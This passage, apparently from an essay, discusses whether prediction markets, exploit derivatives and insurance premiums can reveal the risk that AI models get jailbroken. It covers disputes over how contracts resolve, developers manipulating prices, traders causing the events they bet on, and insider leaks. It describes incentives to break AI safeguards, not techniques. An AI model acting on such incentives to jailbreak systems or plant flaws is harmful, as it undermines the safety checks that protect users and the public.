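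Prediction markets can settle even a simple question differently. According to Bloomberg Law's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026), traders argued over whether the rapper Cardi B's dancing at the Super Bowl was a "performance". Polymarket decided it was, while Kalshi essentially refunded the bets. Questions about AI are probably harder to settle. Jacob Pfau, of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, estimated that fewer than 5% of Polymarket's markets were contentious but thought AI questions on Manifold and Metaculus, a forecasting site, were much less clear.

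Pressman's rule required three respected experts to say publicly that jailbreaks were solved, and he would judge who qualified. He was on his own list of possible experts and held Yes contracts. When a trader pointed this out, he offered to sell them and promised to write a full explanation if his own endorsement decided the result. His reputation may have been enough of a safeguard with play money at stake, but a judge with $50,000 of contracts would need much closer supervision.

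sirdarckcat suggested spreading decisions over several referees, or settling contracts on a prepared computer with hidden "flags" that only a successful attacker could reach. A flag leaves little room for argument. But it works best for attacks that take control of a machine, since a jailbreak produces text that somebody still has to judge.

### An issuer that buys its own good news

A developer could buy "No" contracts on its own system to lower the apparent chance of a break, then advertise the lower price. This costs little in a thin market. The Polymarket contract on foreign use of Fable 5 had $1,930 in open orders, while OpenAI's reward for a biology jailbreak is $50,000.

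In a market with capable searchers, the same purchase exposes the developer to a loss. Rao and colleagues describe a version of their example in which Adam is sure that nobody can fix the bug, so he bets $195 against Beth's $5. If she fixes it, she gains $195. A developer that bets on the same terms that nobody will find a vulnerability is offering a $195 bounty, already in escrow, to anyone who takes the other side and finds one, even if it placed the bet to manipulate the market.

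The implied chance of a break is 2.5% whether the developer puts up $195 or $195,000, but only the larger sum would give an expert much reason to search. Anyone using the price as evidence needs to know how much money is behind it and who put it up. Bugmark keeps traders anonymous, so a developer could take both sides through an accomplice, at no risk to itself.

Traders can manipulate the price with false news. sirdarckcat mentions forged security announcements and expects well-informed traders to profit by correcting the price. Masnick (2026) is less optimistic and argues in *prediction markets* that current markets distort information. He also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Polymarket advertised through influencers who faked winning bets.

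### Traders who cause the event

Anyone who can bring about an event can profit from a contract on it. Fortune (2025) reports cases in American basketball and baseball alleging that players changed how they played so that bettors would win. In October 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) told investors to take the price seriously because traders had real money at risk. But Anthropic decides whether to pause, so anyone who could influence the decision could have bet on it first.

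When the event is a break, this danger also lets the market work as a bounty. A searcher buys Yes, breaks the system and collects, just as Beth buys "fixed" and repairs the bug. Whether this is desirable depends on what the contract requires. A demonstration on a test system hurts nobody, but *By 2025, a large scale hacking attack relies heavily on LLM hacking* requires an attack that costs its victims more than $10 million and is reported in the press. That market used play money, but a large real-money market with the same rule would pay someone to carry out the attack.

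Even a harmless test can lead to a harmful disclosure. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for biology jailbreaks that searchers report in confidence, whereas an exploit derivative pays once the break is public knowledge. sirdarckcat would let the finder either tell the vendor or publish everything. The trades themselves may also reveal information. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes how bets by insiders have exposed military plans. Criminals could similarly infer from a sudden rise in the price of a bet on a break that a working jailbreak exists.

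A market could exclude people with inside knowledge. The rules Solflare lists for the Claude 5 contract bar anyone who holds important non-public information. In a market on a safety claim, such a rule might exclude the people whose knowledge would make the price informative, such as the developer's staff and searchers who had just found a jailbreak. sirdarckcat argues that freelance searchers differ from corporate insiders because they work from public code and usually owe no legal duty to other traders. This argument is weaker for someone who has signed OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement.

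A programmer could also plant a flaw and bet on its discovery. sirdarckcat replies that traders who have bet on security will pay to strengthen the code, and that making it safer should be as profitable as sabotaging it. This seems too optimistic, since a saboteur only needs to add one flaw, while defenders have to remove every flaw.

### Insurance premiums

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, so a low premium could be evidence that a system is safe. In 2012 Udo Helmbrecht, then head of the EU's cybersecurity agency, said a developed insurance market would put "a true cost on cyber incidents" (Insurance Journal, 2012). *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy* (2017) quotes the chair of a US Senate subcommittee, who hoped insurers would offer lower premiums to companies with better security.

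No insurer or AI developer appears to have published a premium or warranty that discloses the risk of a jailbreak. Outsiders would have trouble working out the probability from a premium alone. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a $10,000 premium could cover a 1% chance of losing $1 million or a 10% chance of losing $100,000. The policy would also cover only losses the customer can claim, which might leave out most of the harm to other people.

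Premiums also depend on how many customers might claim at once. The security researcher Thorsten Holz discussed Böhme's ideas in a 2008 mailing-list post, *Faster, smashter*, and named monoculture (the widespread use of the same software) as an obstacle to these markets. If thousands of companies rely on one AI model, a single universal jailbreak could affect all of them in the same week. An insurer would have to charge extra for that risk, so a widely used model could cost more to insure than a weaker model with few users.
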